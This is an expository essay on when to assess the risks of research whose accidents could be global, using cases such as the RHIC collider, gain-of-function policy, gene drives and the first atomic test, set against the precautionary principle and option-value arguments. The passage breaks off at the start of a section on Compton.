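# Assessing the risk before or after the design: research whose accidents could be global

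## What it means to assess a risk before or after the design

On 3 July 1999, a beam of gold nuclei made its first full lap of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. That month the laboratory's director, John Marburger, began to assemble a committee of physicists to review whether the machine's collisions could destroy the Earth, according to the laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999).

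Some research could, if it went wrong, do irreversible harm to people everywhere. In an *ex ante assessment*, researchers, funders or governments finish assessing the risk of such research before anyone chooses a design, while every alternative is still open. They can also set the level of risk they will accept at that stage. In an *after-the-fact assessment*, they assess the risk after that choice, when the machine or even the result may already exist. The timing determines what they can still change. Brookhaven's committee could have advised delay or cancellation, but asking for a different machine would have meant writing off a construction project that had begun in 1991, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) Begins Smashing Atoms*.

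### The stages of a research project

Most projects pass through six stages, though the order can vary and the stages can overlap.

| Stage | What happens | What people can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers decide what they want to find out | The whole method, including whether to experiment at all |
| Design | They choose the method, the scale, and the machine or organism | The design, at the price of planning again |
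| Funding | A funder accepts the proposal and pays | The conditions on money not yet spent |
| Construction | Engineers build the machine, or biologists make the organism | How to operate it, and whether to use it |
| Experiment | Researchers run it | Whether to repeat it, and how much to publish |
| Publication | They release methods and results | Very little, since readers keep what they have learned |

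*Commitment* is the point along this line after which changing or dropping a design means losing money, time or reputation already invested in it. The *precautionary ordering* is the rule that assessment must come before commitment. It concerns when to look at a risk, unlike the precautionary principle, which is a family of principles about how to respond to unproven threats.

Commitments to large public facilities are visible because officials sign for them. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), officials approve in turn the need for a project, the choice among alternatives, the cost and performance baseline, the start of construction and the start of operations. Under older department guidance, each of these "critical decisions" allows a project to enter its next phase "and to commit resources". In this scheme,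 an assessment counts as ex ante only if it is finished before officials choose among the alternatives.

In biology the stages are closer together. A virologist usually designs an experiment in order to write the grant proposal, so a review of the proposal comes after the design, but while it is still easy to change. A standing rule on funding can affect research before the design. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, the government now bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed part makes pathogens more dangerous. Researchers who know of the ban have a reason not to design such an experiment.

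Making an altered virus creates a hazard immediately, whereas a finished collider is harmless until someone switches it on.

Suk, Bartels and colleagues (2014), in *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health*, sorted protective measures by phase of research. Before the research, public health specialists can weigh its benefits against its risks and help plan the experiments. During it, staff follow safety procedures and report accidents promptly. Afterwards, the specialists can help judge what the findings are worth. They argue that discussions of risk and benefit in this field "nearly always occur too late". They were writing an opinion article and counted no cases, but they could point to the bird flu experiments as a prominent example.

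### Four meanings of "after the fact"

An assessment can come after the design, after the construction, after the experiment or after the accident. Reviewers of a grant proposal assess the risk after the design, when they can still ask for a safer method or refuse the money. Brookhaven's committee did so after the construction but before the collider produced its first collisions in June 2000. Suk and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization held its consultation on the bird flu work in February 2012, after the researchers had completed it. The remaining decisions were what to publish and what to allow next.

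*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) gives a clear case of assessment after the accident. In April 1964 the launch of a US navigation satellite failed, and its power source, which held about a kilogram of plutonium-238, burned up in the atmosphere. The designers had intended this because they thought it better to scatter the material over the globe than to let it fall on one population. Researchers later took more than 60 soil samples around the world and found the plutonium in both hemispheres. Engineers redesigned the generators to survive a failed launch, and after two later accidents the generators reached the sea floor intact.

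People learned from the accident, but not how many cancers it caused. Cancers take years to appear, and nobody can tell those caused by the plutonium from those that would have occurred anyway. Johnson estimated 152 deaths by scaling down NASA's forecast for a larger accident, but no one can check that figure against actual patients.

An accident that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it, so people can assess such a risk after the design, the construction or the experiment, but never after the accident. Even an assessment after the experiment may be unreliable if the effects take a long time to appear. One fear about RHIC was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter on contact. A single collision could start this process, which could then go unnoticed for years or decades, so a review after the experiment might find nothing wrong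 even though the harm had already begun.

### What people can settle early

"Assessing the risk first" is common shorthand for three tasks: setting a limit on acceptable risk, searching for hazards, and setting safety requirements. A project can settle any one of these and leave the others open.

An *acceptable-risk limit* is the highest probability of a given harm at which a project may go ahead. It can be set without knowing the project's design. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites the UK's National Radiological Protection Board, which required the risk of serious harm to health from a nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. The board also required operators to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk until it fell below 1 in a million. Both figures applied in advance to every proposed site.

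In a *search for hazards*, specialists list the ways the work could cause harm and test each against the evidence. They often need only a rough idea of the design. Robert Jaffe and his three colleagues on the Brookhaven committee made this point in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They regarded black holes and a collapse of the vacuum as general concerns, which physicists ought to consider whenever a new machine reaches higher energies, and strangelets as a special concern for a machine that collides heavy nuclei. Physicists could therefore have examined the general concerns for colliders as a class, and strangelets as soon as anyone proposed to use heavy nuclei.

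*Safety requirements* are the conditions that a design must meet. The Department of Energy requires designers of new nuclear facilities to follow a technical standard for integrating safety analysis into the design. According to a 2007 document from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), the designers write a series of safety reports, which the Department must approve before the project moves to its next phase of design or construction.

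On 12 August 1999 Martha Krebs, who directed the Department's Office of Science, approved the start of operations at RHIC on the ground that the project had satisfied all environment, safety and health requirements. The committee on disaster scenarios had not yet reported. Its conclusion, that it saw no reason for delay, came out on 6 October with Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). When the committee later revised its report, it wrote, in a passage that Kent quotes, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit."

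Deciding whether to proceed requires both a risk figure and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Kent proposed agreeing on the limit ahead of time and studying whether an experiment can meet it well in advance, with experts who have no stake in the outcome.

### What makes an accident global

Most laboratory accidents stay local. A fire or a chemical leak may kill people nearby, but the fire burns out or the chemical disperses, and others can come to help. An accident becomes global when the harm spreads by itself, nobody can contain it, and it reaches people who never consented to the risk.

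A contagious virus is the clearest example, since each person it infects can infect others. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, an article on the misuse of published research, treats pathogens engineered for transmissibility or virulence as a possible source of the largest biological disasters. The plutonium of 1964 is a partial example. The winds carried it everywhere and nobody could collect it, but the amount could not grow, which limited the damage.

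Johnson adds to the description that the trigger is small. A single navigation error, or one collision between two nuclei, could release disproportionately large forces. He sets climate change apart because whole societies have to emit carbon dioxide for decades to cause it. The distinction matters for research because a single laboratory or experiment can provide a small trigger.

Johnson also explains why the usual legal remedy fails. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, the court held that a person who keeps something dangerous on his land does so at his own peril, and must pay if it escapes and does damage. A laboratory that risks the lives of millions acts, in his phrase, "at everyone's peril". It could never pay for the damage, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it almost no reason to take more care.

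### Expected deaths, bounds and estimates

Comparing a remote chance of an enormous disaster with a likely but small one requires a common measure. The usual one is *expected deaths*, the probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

expected deaths = probability × deaths

Johnson's example is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, which comes to 100 expected deaths. The 100 is an average over many such gambles. In any one of them, either nobody dies or a million people do.

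There is dispute over whether the average is a fair measure. Kent applied it to RHIC. One group of physicists had argued that the chance of catastrophe over the machine's life was below 2 in 100 million. With a world population of six billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, a member of that group, called the multiplication "absurd" in *New Scientist*. His objection is understandable, because a typical American ignores a similar annual risk of dying in a shark attack.

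Kent replied with two assumptions from standard risk analysis. A gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, and the loss of many lives is at least as bad as the loss of one life multiplied by their number. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn from it, though a defender of the experiment could still argue that its benefits justify the risk. Expected deaths also leave out everyone who would never be born. By Kent's rough and admittedly controversial estimate, counting them makes the loss about ten million times greater.

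The 120 is a ceiling because the probability behind it was a *risk bound*, a figure that the true risk does not exceed if the argument for it is sound. A *risk estimate* is a judgement of what the risk is. Physicists usually obtain a bound from something that has not happened. Suppose that nature has run a process like the planned experiment 3,000 times without disaster. If each run carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a record this clean would occur only about 5% of the time, and a higher chance would make it rarer still. The record is therefore evidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 1,000 per run, but not that it is close to that figure, and it may be zero. The argument fails if the natural process differs from the experiment in some way that matters.

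Kent advises supposing that the true risk equals the bound and asking whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, though it may be when combined with other arguments. Further research can also improve a weak bound, but there is little time for it once a machine is ready to run.

A different weakness of estimates is that they depend on someone having thought of the right causes. Before NASA's Cassini probe swung past the Earth in August 1999 carrying 33 kilograms of plutonium, the agency estimated the chance that a software error would send it off course at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because part of its software used English instead of metric units. That loss makes so small a number hard to believe, although one failure on a different mission does not refute the Cassini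 estimate.

### Accident and misuse

The risks discussed so far are accidents, but research can also help someone who intends harm. Biologists distinguish the two with the terms *biosafety* and *biosecurity*. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a paper on a screening tool for researchers, defines biosafety measures as those that prevent the unintentional release of a dangerous agent, and biosecurity measures as those that prevent its intentional release.

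Misuse is harder to assess than accidents. An engineer can study how often a filter fails, but it is hard to know how a hostile person might use a particular piece of knowledge, as Gronvall observes in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017). Assessors can overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. Suk and colleagues warn against assuming that a published method is easy to copy, since advanced laboratory work also depends on practical skill that papers do not convey.

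Rules for biology nevertheless deal with both accidents and misuse, because the same experiment creates both risks. A laboratory that makes a more transmissible virus has an organism that could escape and knowledge that could be misused. The central term of these rules, *dual-use research of concern*, means well-meant life-science research whose knowledge, products or methods could be directly misused to do serious harm. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, found that over a decade the debate had largely switched from biosecurity (preventing misuse) to biosafety (preventing accidents). The current US rules stem from a presidential order on the "Safety and Security" of biological research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the federal health-emergency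 office.

An accident becomes possible as soon as the organism exists, while misuse by outsiders becomes possible mainly once they can learn the method, often at publication. Editors who hold back a paper may therefore still hinder misuse, but by then the laboratory has already risked an accident, and that risk continues for as long as it stores the organism.

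## The argument for assessing first, and the objections to it

The argument for the precautionary ordering rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can repair the harm, pay for it or learn from it.
2. As researchers and funders commit themselves to a design, they lose the freedom to change it.
3. People who have committed themselves to a project judge its risks in favour of going on.
4. An early assessment can find enough to be useful.
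5. An early assessment gains more than it costs in delay and in research forgone.

The argument needs only one of premises 2 and 3, because each gives a separate reason why people might ignore a late warning. It also needs all of the other premises.

### Harm that nobody can repair, pay for or learn from

As Johnson argues, the prospect of a lawsuit does almost nothing to prevent a global accident. For US government research, it is a weak deterrent even when the accident is small. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people claim money after an injury, but it does not let them ask a court to stop a dangerous activity beforehand. It also excludes claims about decisions that involve policy judgement, and courts interpret that exception broadly. In a 2012 case, a bomb technician was leaning into a wrecked car during a training exercise when a government employee winched the car's door, injuring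 her head. She lost because the court held that using a winch was part of deciding how to run the exercise.

Johnson argues that lawsuits may be needed to make scientists careful, even when an accident would kill them along with everyone else. His reason is moral hazard, the economists' term for a situation in which one person enjoys a benefit and others bear much of the risk. He gives the example of Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to watch the glowing plasma outside. His assigned seat was below, next to the escape hatch he was supposed to open in an emergency. He put the whole crew in more danger, including himself, but thought the view was worth it. A physicist whose experiment endangers billions of people likewise bears a tiny share of the risk but gets a much larger share of the credit for a discovery.

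Another answer is to require researchers to buy liability insurance, a proposal Rozell (2020) discusses in *Dangerous Science*, a book on science policy for working scientists. He thinks the expense would encourage responsible behaviour, perhaps more than any other single measure. But he points out that insurers have a poor record with rare but very large risks, such as the mortgage losses of 2008, and that some research offends values that have no price. No insurer could pay out after a global catastrophe. An insurer would also have to examine the research before setting a premium, so the proposal would bring the assessment forward instead of replacing it.

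The claim that people cannot learn from such accidents is weaker in biology than in physics. According to figures that Rozell cites, US laboratories reported 639 accidental releases of dangerous agents and toxins between 2004 and 2010, 14 of them at laboratories with the highest level of containment. Biologists can use such records to study how often agents escape without waiting for a pandemic. The records are less useful for predicting how far an altered virus would spread after escaping. Physicists have no small accidents to study for a hypothetical disaster such as a runaway strangelet.

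"Irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward, and he distinguishes two more useful meanings. A step may be irreversible because it removes flexibility that people will want later, or because it destroys something unique. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be irreversible in both ways, whereas money can mostly replace a ruined laboratory.

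### The shrinking freedom to change a design

Protest against the Cassini space probe peaked in the months before its 1997 launch. The protesters mainly feared the planned swing past the Earth, but NASA could not drop this manoeuvre and keep the mission, because no rocket was powerful enough to send the probe straight to Saturn. Johnson makes a similar point about RHIC. The collisions were both the purpose of the machine and the source of the alleged danger, so removing the risk would have meant closing the project when billions of dollars had already been spent and many careers depended on it.

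A rational funder has less reason to stop a dangerous project near its end than before it starts, because less remains to be paid for the same results. An economist might object that money already spent should not matter, so the funder should stop the project as readily at either point. But suppose that a project costs 10, its results are worth 12, and its risk amounts to an expected loss of 5. Before the start, the funder compares 12 with a total of 15 and is right to refuse. Once 9 has been spent, only 1 remains to be paid and the risk is unchanged, so the funder compares 12 with 6 and is right to go ahead.

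A project can also be changed late without being cancelled. Kent thought that physicists could have greatly strengthened the case for RHIC's safety with more theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious trial runs before the full experiment. Johnson replies that such changes may be politically impossible even if they are technically possible, because an agency that admits it must delay a project that might destroy the Earth could lose its funding altogether. This conjecture is plausible, but it applies mainly to large public projects. A biologist who has planned but not begun an experiment with a dangerous strain can often switch to another strain, losing some weeks' work.

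### How committed people judge risks

Johnson gives several reasons to distrust a laboratory's judgement of its own risks. Agencies try to survive, and their staff have careers to protect. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* named NASA's wish to avoid delays as an important reason why safety suffered. Mullane recalled that astronauts were terrified of saying anything that might lose them their place on a flight, even when their own lives were at stake. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, then head of physics at Brookhaven, wrote that he would bar physicists, however good, from its accelerator if their temperament might harm the cooperative spirit. Johnson infers that a physicist there who took a disaster scenario at all seriously could expect to suffer for it. But Goudsmit wrote this four decades before the dispute over RHIC, and he did not mention safety.

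The clearest case of a committed scientist deciding alone is Arthur Compton's approval of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago during the Second World War. Compton, Fermi's superior, knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster, but he chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, a lawyer. He later explained that Hutchins could only have refused, and that refusing would have been wrong. The reactor worked safely, but that does not settle whether Compton was entitled to take the risk on the city's behalf.

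Johnson also draws on psychology experiments, which have found that people care much more about avoiding an immediate loss than a distant one, and that they worry too much about certain losses and too little about larger but uncertain ones. Experts do slightly better than other people on some of these biases, but no study had shown that they were less biased towards avoiding immediate losses, and they tend to be more overconfident. Working in groups does not clearly help either.

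Most of this evidence is about who should assess a risk, and little of it is about when. Overconfidence affects a scientist who is drafting a proposal as well as one who is about to switch on a machine. Fear of an immediate loss does depend on timing, because a scientist must first have a project to lose. Rozell makes the same point from his study of research controversies, arguing that researchers have a financial interest in the work once funding arrives and become emotionally attached to it in time. Neither he nor Johnson cites a study comparing how the same people judged the same risk before and after committing themselves. The premise therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, some telling cases and laboratory findings about people in general.

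Assessment by outsiders removes one source of bias, even when it comes late. Johnson himself recommends judges, who have no stake in the research and can recognise signs of haste or self-interest without understanding the physics. But late assessors still have to persuade an agency that has already spent its money, and they depend on its staff for much of what they know about the machine. Early assessment does not guarantee impartiality either, because the people who want to do the research are usually the first to describe its risks. Kent therefore asked for both limits agreed in advance and assessors with no stake in the experiment.

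### What an early assessment can find

The most serious objection comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what others now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

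The early history of nuclear physics supports him. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a uranium nucleus might split. Fermi dismissed the idea, and other leading physicists of the decade also thought fission was impossible. Robert Oppenheimer changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. If a government had asked the best physicists in 1934 to assess the risks of bombarding uranium with neutrons, they would probably have left out fission, the most important risk.

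Collingridge was mainly concerned with how a technology affects society once millions of people use it. Nobody could have predicted suburbs and traffic jams by inspecting an early car. Predicting how one experiment might go wrong is a narrower task, and assessors can often do it from a description of the materials and the method.

One example is the gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so that a few released animals could spread it through a wild species. Biologists hope to use one to eliminate malaria, either by making mosquitoes resistant to the parasite or by wiping out the species that carry it. According to Rozell, researchers first proposed building such drives with the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2014. Mathematical models then showed that the first designs would be highly invasive, and Kevin Esvelt, who had helped to originate the idea, argued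 that scientists must modify them before any field trial. He and his colleagues devised drives in several parts, which lose one part after another over the generations and then die out. They discovered the danger by calculation after the first designs but before anyone had released an animal, so the warning came early enough for field trials. By then, however, another group had already inadvertently created a CRISPR gene drive in laboratory fruit flies, a result it published in 2015.

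A late risk assessment is not always much better informed than an early one. Rozell reports that experts put the annual chance of bird flu research causing a pandemic anywhere from more than 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10 billion. They disagreed this widely even though researchers had already done the experiments that started the dispute.

Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistakes. Applied to research, this favours designs whose failures would stay small and counts heavily against an experiment whose failure nobody could correct. His dilemma is therefore a reason to expect less from early assessment and to keep assessing as knowledge improves, but it does not show that early assessment is useless. Some hazards will still go unrecognised, as fission did in 1934.

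### The cost of delay and of research forgone

Research also prevents harm, so delaying it can kill people. Rozell gives an estimate of about half a million malaria deaths a year, mostly of children. If a gene drive could end the disease, a review that delayed it by a year would lead to about half a million deaths. That figure assumes the drive would work completely and at once, but even a small fraction of those deaths would be a great loss if the review found nothing.

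Kent considered a similar objection about physics. He conceded that a very low limit on catastrophic risk might be too strict, because basic research has a small chance of producing a discovery that saves many lives. He also accepted that more cautious rules might delay some interesting experiments and prevent others. But he thought it indefensible to assume that every interesting experiment must take place and to use each risk analysis to justify that conclusion. He saw no sign yet that caution would make ordinary life or science impossible, and said people could revise the rules if it did.

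This calculation is hard to do in general because nobody knows how to value research that has not happened. Rozell reviews attempts to measure the benefits of research by jobs, economic growth, publications, patents and expert opinion, and finds that the results cannot be compared with one another. The harm from a delay also depends on when it occurs. Delaying a collider by a year before construction mostly postpones its discoveries, but once the machine is finished, the laboratory also has to pay for idle equipment and staff.

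Premise 5 thus depends more on the case than the other premises do. It is easy to defend for a physics experiment whose results nobody urgently needs, and much harder to defend for a vaccine during an epidemic. It also depends on how much people can learn while they wait.

### Option value

Economists have a way to calculate what waiting is worth. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area now, which could not be undone, or preserve it and keep the option of developing it later. They showed that when people expect to learn more about the benefits of preservation, they should develop less now than a comparison of average benefits would justify. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. Both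 results hold even for people who are not averse to risk.

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, when one of the choices cannot be undone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 80. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 on average, so a funder who must decide today should approve it. If a year's study costing 2 would reveal whether the experiment is safe, the funder could wait and go ahead only if the answer was favourable, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is better by 6, even though going ahead now also has a positive average value.

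This result holds only if the study reveals something new and the funder is still free to refuse when the answer arrives. Without new information, a year of waiting would only bring a loss of 2. Even an accurate study brings no benefit if commitments have made refusal impossible, so the timing of an assessment matters as well as its quality.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies the idea to regulation. He argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The comparison with a financial option is useful because it shows that flexibility has a price. The same reasoning can also support faster approval of a treatment, because the deaths that occur while it is under review are irreversible too.

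### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the premises fit together. Suppose that a proposed design is bad, meaning too dangerous to carry out, with probability p. An early review catches a bad design with probability e, and the researchers then drop it. A late review catches a bad design with probability l, but by then the researchers stop only with probability s. The probability that a bad design goes ahead is:

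- with an early review only, p(1 − e)
- with a late review only, p(1 − ls)
- with both reviews, p(1 − e)(1 − ls), if their misses are independent

Let p = 0.1, e = 0.6, l = 0.9 and s = 0.5. The late reviewers catch nine bad designs in ten, while the early reviewers catch six. Yet the early review alone leaves a risk of 0.04 and the late review alone leaves 0.055, because researchers ignore half of the late warnings. Both reviews together leave 0.022.

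Early review beats late review only if e exceeds ls. With these figures, s must be below two thirds. An institution that reliably stops dangerous projects at the last moment would do better with a late review, if it could have only one. Johnson's evidence suggests that s is less than 1 for large government projects, but he does not measure it. The Collingridge dilemma, in these terms, is that e is low because people know little early on, and s is low because they can change little later.

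The example favours early review by assuming that researchers always act on its warnings. If they ignored more than a quarter of them, early review would lose its advantage.

It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the early reviewers wrongly condemn one good design in ten. Out of 100 designs, 90 good and 10 bad, they would reject 9 good ones along with 6 bad ones. Before anyone has chosen a design, a rejection usually means choosing another, so these mistakes do much less harm than they would if each one meant scrapping a finished machine.

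The figure for both reviews assumes that the late reviewers are no more likely to miss a design that the early reviewers missed. If the same specialists conduct both reviews, they may make the same mistakes in each. In the worst case, the early reviewers also miss every bad design that the late reviewers would miss. Of the 4 bad designs in 100 that survive the early review, the late reviewers would then catch 3, and researchers would abandon half of those. The remaining risk would be 0.025 instead of 0.022, still lower than with either review alone. The precautionary ordering requires an early assessment but does not rule out a later one.

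### How the ordering differs from the precautionary principle

A critic might suspect that the ordering rule is the precautionary principle under another name, with the same faults. The principle has many versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two famous ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 makes the weaker claim that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts more emphasis on the duty to take such measures.

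Weak versions of the precautionary principle attract little opposition, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls them sensible. The controversy is about strong versions, which require caution until someone has established safety. Sunstein (2003) sums these up as "better safe than sorry". The main objection is that they forbid everything, including precaution. For example, releasing a gene drive might damage an ecosystem, but not releasing one leaves people to die of malaria. Nobody can prove either course safe, so a rule that requires proof of safety prohibits both.

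One response is to limit the principle to cases where it gives a definite answer. Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) begins from the complaint that the principle has no accepted definition. It defends a version based on the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using this rule from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care little about what they could gain beyond the worst outcome of the cautious option, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He adds that the threats must be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

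Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's version and instead proposes a handful of separate practices, drawn from navigation, that cannot be ranked by strength. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a dispute over logic, in which Martin Peterson argued that precautionary decision rules conflict with attractive principles of rational choice, and Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proof relies on overly restrictive assumptions about uncertainty and preferences.

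*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to the worst case. Some people dislike acting on unknown probabilities. Others would pay more attention to bad outcomes even if they knew the probabilities exactly. The second reason is the better basis for precaution, according to the paper.

Sunstein accepts precaution for two kinds of harm. He supports making sacrifices now to keep open the option of preventing irreversible harm, and he recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The table compares what people would have to accept under each position.

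| Position | What people must accept | What it tells them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Consider cost-effective protection |
| Strong precaution | Unproven safety is a reason to refuse | Hold back until someone shows the activity to be safe |
| Gardiner's maximin version | Probabilities are unreliable, the extra gains matter little and the worst outcomes are unacceptable | Choose the option with the least bad worst case |
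| Sunstein on irreversible harm | Flexibility is worth paying for | Pay to keep prevention possible |
| Sunstein on catastrophic harm | The worst case deserves special attention | Take extra precautions against it |
| Precautionary ordering | An assessment might change the choice, and is worth its cost | Assess before commitment |

Assessing the risk first requires the fewest assumptions. A funder who trusts the available probabilities, cares a great deal about scientific gains and has no special fear of catastrophe would reject strong precaution and would not meet Gardiner's conditions. Yet in the example of the 90% safe experiment, the same funder would pay for a year's study before deciding, because the study raises the average result from 1 to 7. People who disagree about how much risk to accept can therefore still agree to assess the risk first.

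Assessing first also does not forbid research, as some critics charge, but only postpones the decision about whether to proceed. Opponents of a project could use this to ask for one study after another, and an endless delay amounts to a ban, so an assessment needs a defined scope and a deadline. Some research is so clearly harmless that a formal assessment would waste time.

Assessing first is a weak requirement, so it also protects people less than its supporters might hope. A government could assess an experiment before choosing the design, find a 1% chance of killing millions of people, and approve it without breaking the rule. Preventing such an approval also requires a limit on acceptable risk.

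### Assessment as a way to design experiments

Rozell doubts that a formal assessment can settle a dispute about dangerous research. Analysts must make value judgements throughout, such as which harms to count and how to treat uncertainty, and people who reject those judgements will reject the result. A thorough analysis may increase the controversy by revealing overlooked risks. He therefore advises using an assessment to explore risks and find a safer way to answer the same research question, rather than to defend an experiment already planned.

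Rozell's model is *inherent safety*, which Trevor Kletz introduced to the chemical industry in a 1978 paper called "What you don't have, can't leak". Kletz wanted engineers to remove hazards by using less of a dangerous material, replacing it with a harmless one, handling it under milder conditions, or simplifying the process so that there are fewer opportunities for error. Engineers usually accept a hazard and add alarms, barriers and training to make an accident less likely. Rozell argues that choosing safer materials early in the design reduces risk far more than adding safety systems afterwards. Safer materials can also protect against misuse, since a harmless material is of no use to a terrorist.

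An accident in June 2014 illustrates the difference. Workers at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with live anthrax bacteria. The laboratory had been testing whether a new instrument could identify the species quickly. According to its manufacturer, the instrument could not tell dangerous strains from relatively harmless ones, so a harmless strain would have given the same result. Someone who had considered the hazard while planning the test could have removed it by using such a strain, with almost no drawback. Yet the CDC's report on the accident concentrated on better procedures and mentioned reducing the hazard only once, in the fifth of its eight recommendations.

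Livestock vaccines are another example. Researchers found that when farmers gave the same animals two different vaccines made from weakened live virus, the two viruses could combine into a more dangerous form. The conventional remedy would be stricter rules against giving both vaccines. An inherently safer one would be a vaccine made from inactivated virus, which cannot recombine even if a farmer makes a mistake.

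Both examples bear on the Collingridge dilemma. The assessor needed to know only that the original material was dangerous and that a less dangerous one would serve the same purpose. This did not require estimating the probability of an accident or foreseeing everything that might follow from it. An early assessment can identify a safer substitute even when experts' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of millions.

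Rozell also has a political reason for his advice. In his reading of history, scientists seldom abandon a line of research on moral grounds, and usually continue until it proves unproductive or something better replaces it. His evidence is a series of cases, mostly from biotechnology, rather than a systematic count. If he is right, people who worry about an experiment will achieve more by offering another way to reach its goal than by demanding a ban.

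Looking for safer designs has its own difficulties. A substitute may introduce a new danger that nobody has noticed, so Rozell recommends consulting people with different backgrounds. The safer experiment may also answer a slightly different question, and scientists may disagree about whether the difference matters. Sometimes there is no substitute. Nuclear engineers need radioactive fuel, so they try to design reactors that cannot melt down. A researcher who has spent years mastering one technique may also be reluctant to give it up, even before spending any money on the experiment.

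## The first atomic test and the heavy-ion colliders

As far as Kent could tell, the ignition of the atmosphere by an atomic bomb was the first catastrophe of this kind that scientists seriously examined. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller raised the idea as early as 1942. He suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse hydrogen in air and water into helium, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the planet. Nobody had yet designed a bomb, so the American government would have lost little by dropping the project, though it feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

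At Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the first bombs, Teller gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire. The quotation comes from an excerpt posted by undefined314, a user of the website Physics Forums.

The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The surviving report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, LA-602 by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, is later. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, and IF PAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, to April of that year, but Hackaday puts it before the test. The physicists probably did the calculation before the test and wrote it up afterwards. If so, they could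 still have called off the explosion, but nobody outside the project could check their reasoning.

A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Collisions between nitrogen nuclei supply the energy, but electrons pick up part of it and radiate it away, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. The physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. They also judged clouds of steam raised from the oceans to be less dangerous than the air. The margin of safety narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures.

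The written report on the bomb tested in 1945 came after the test. But it also covered hydrogen bombs, which were not exploded until the 1950s, so for these it was an early assessment. The report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than it had analysed, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

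### Compton's three in a million

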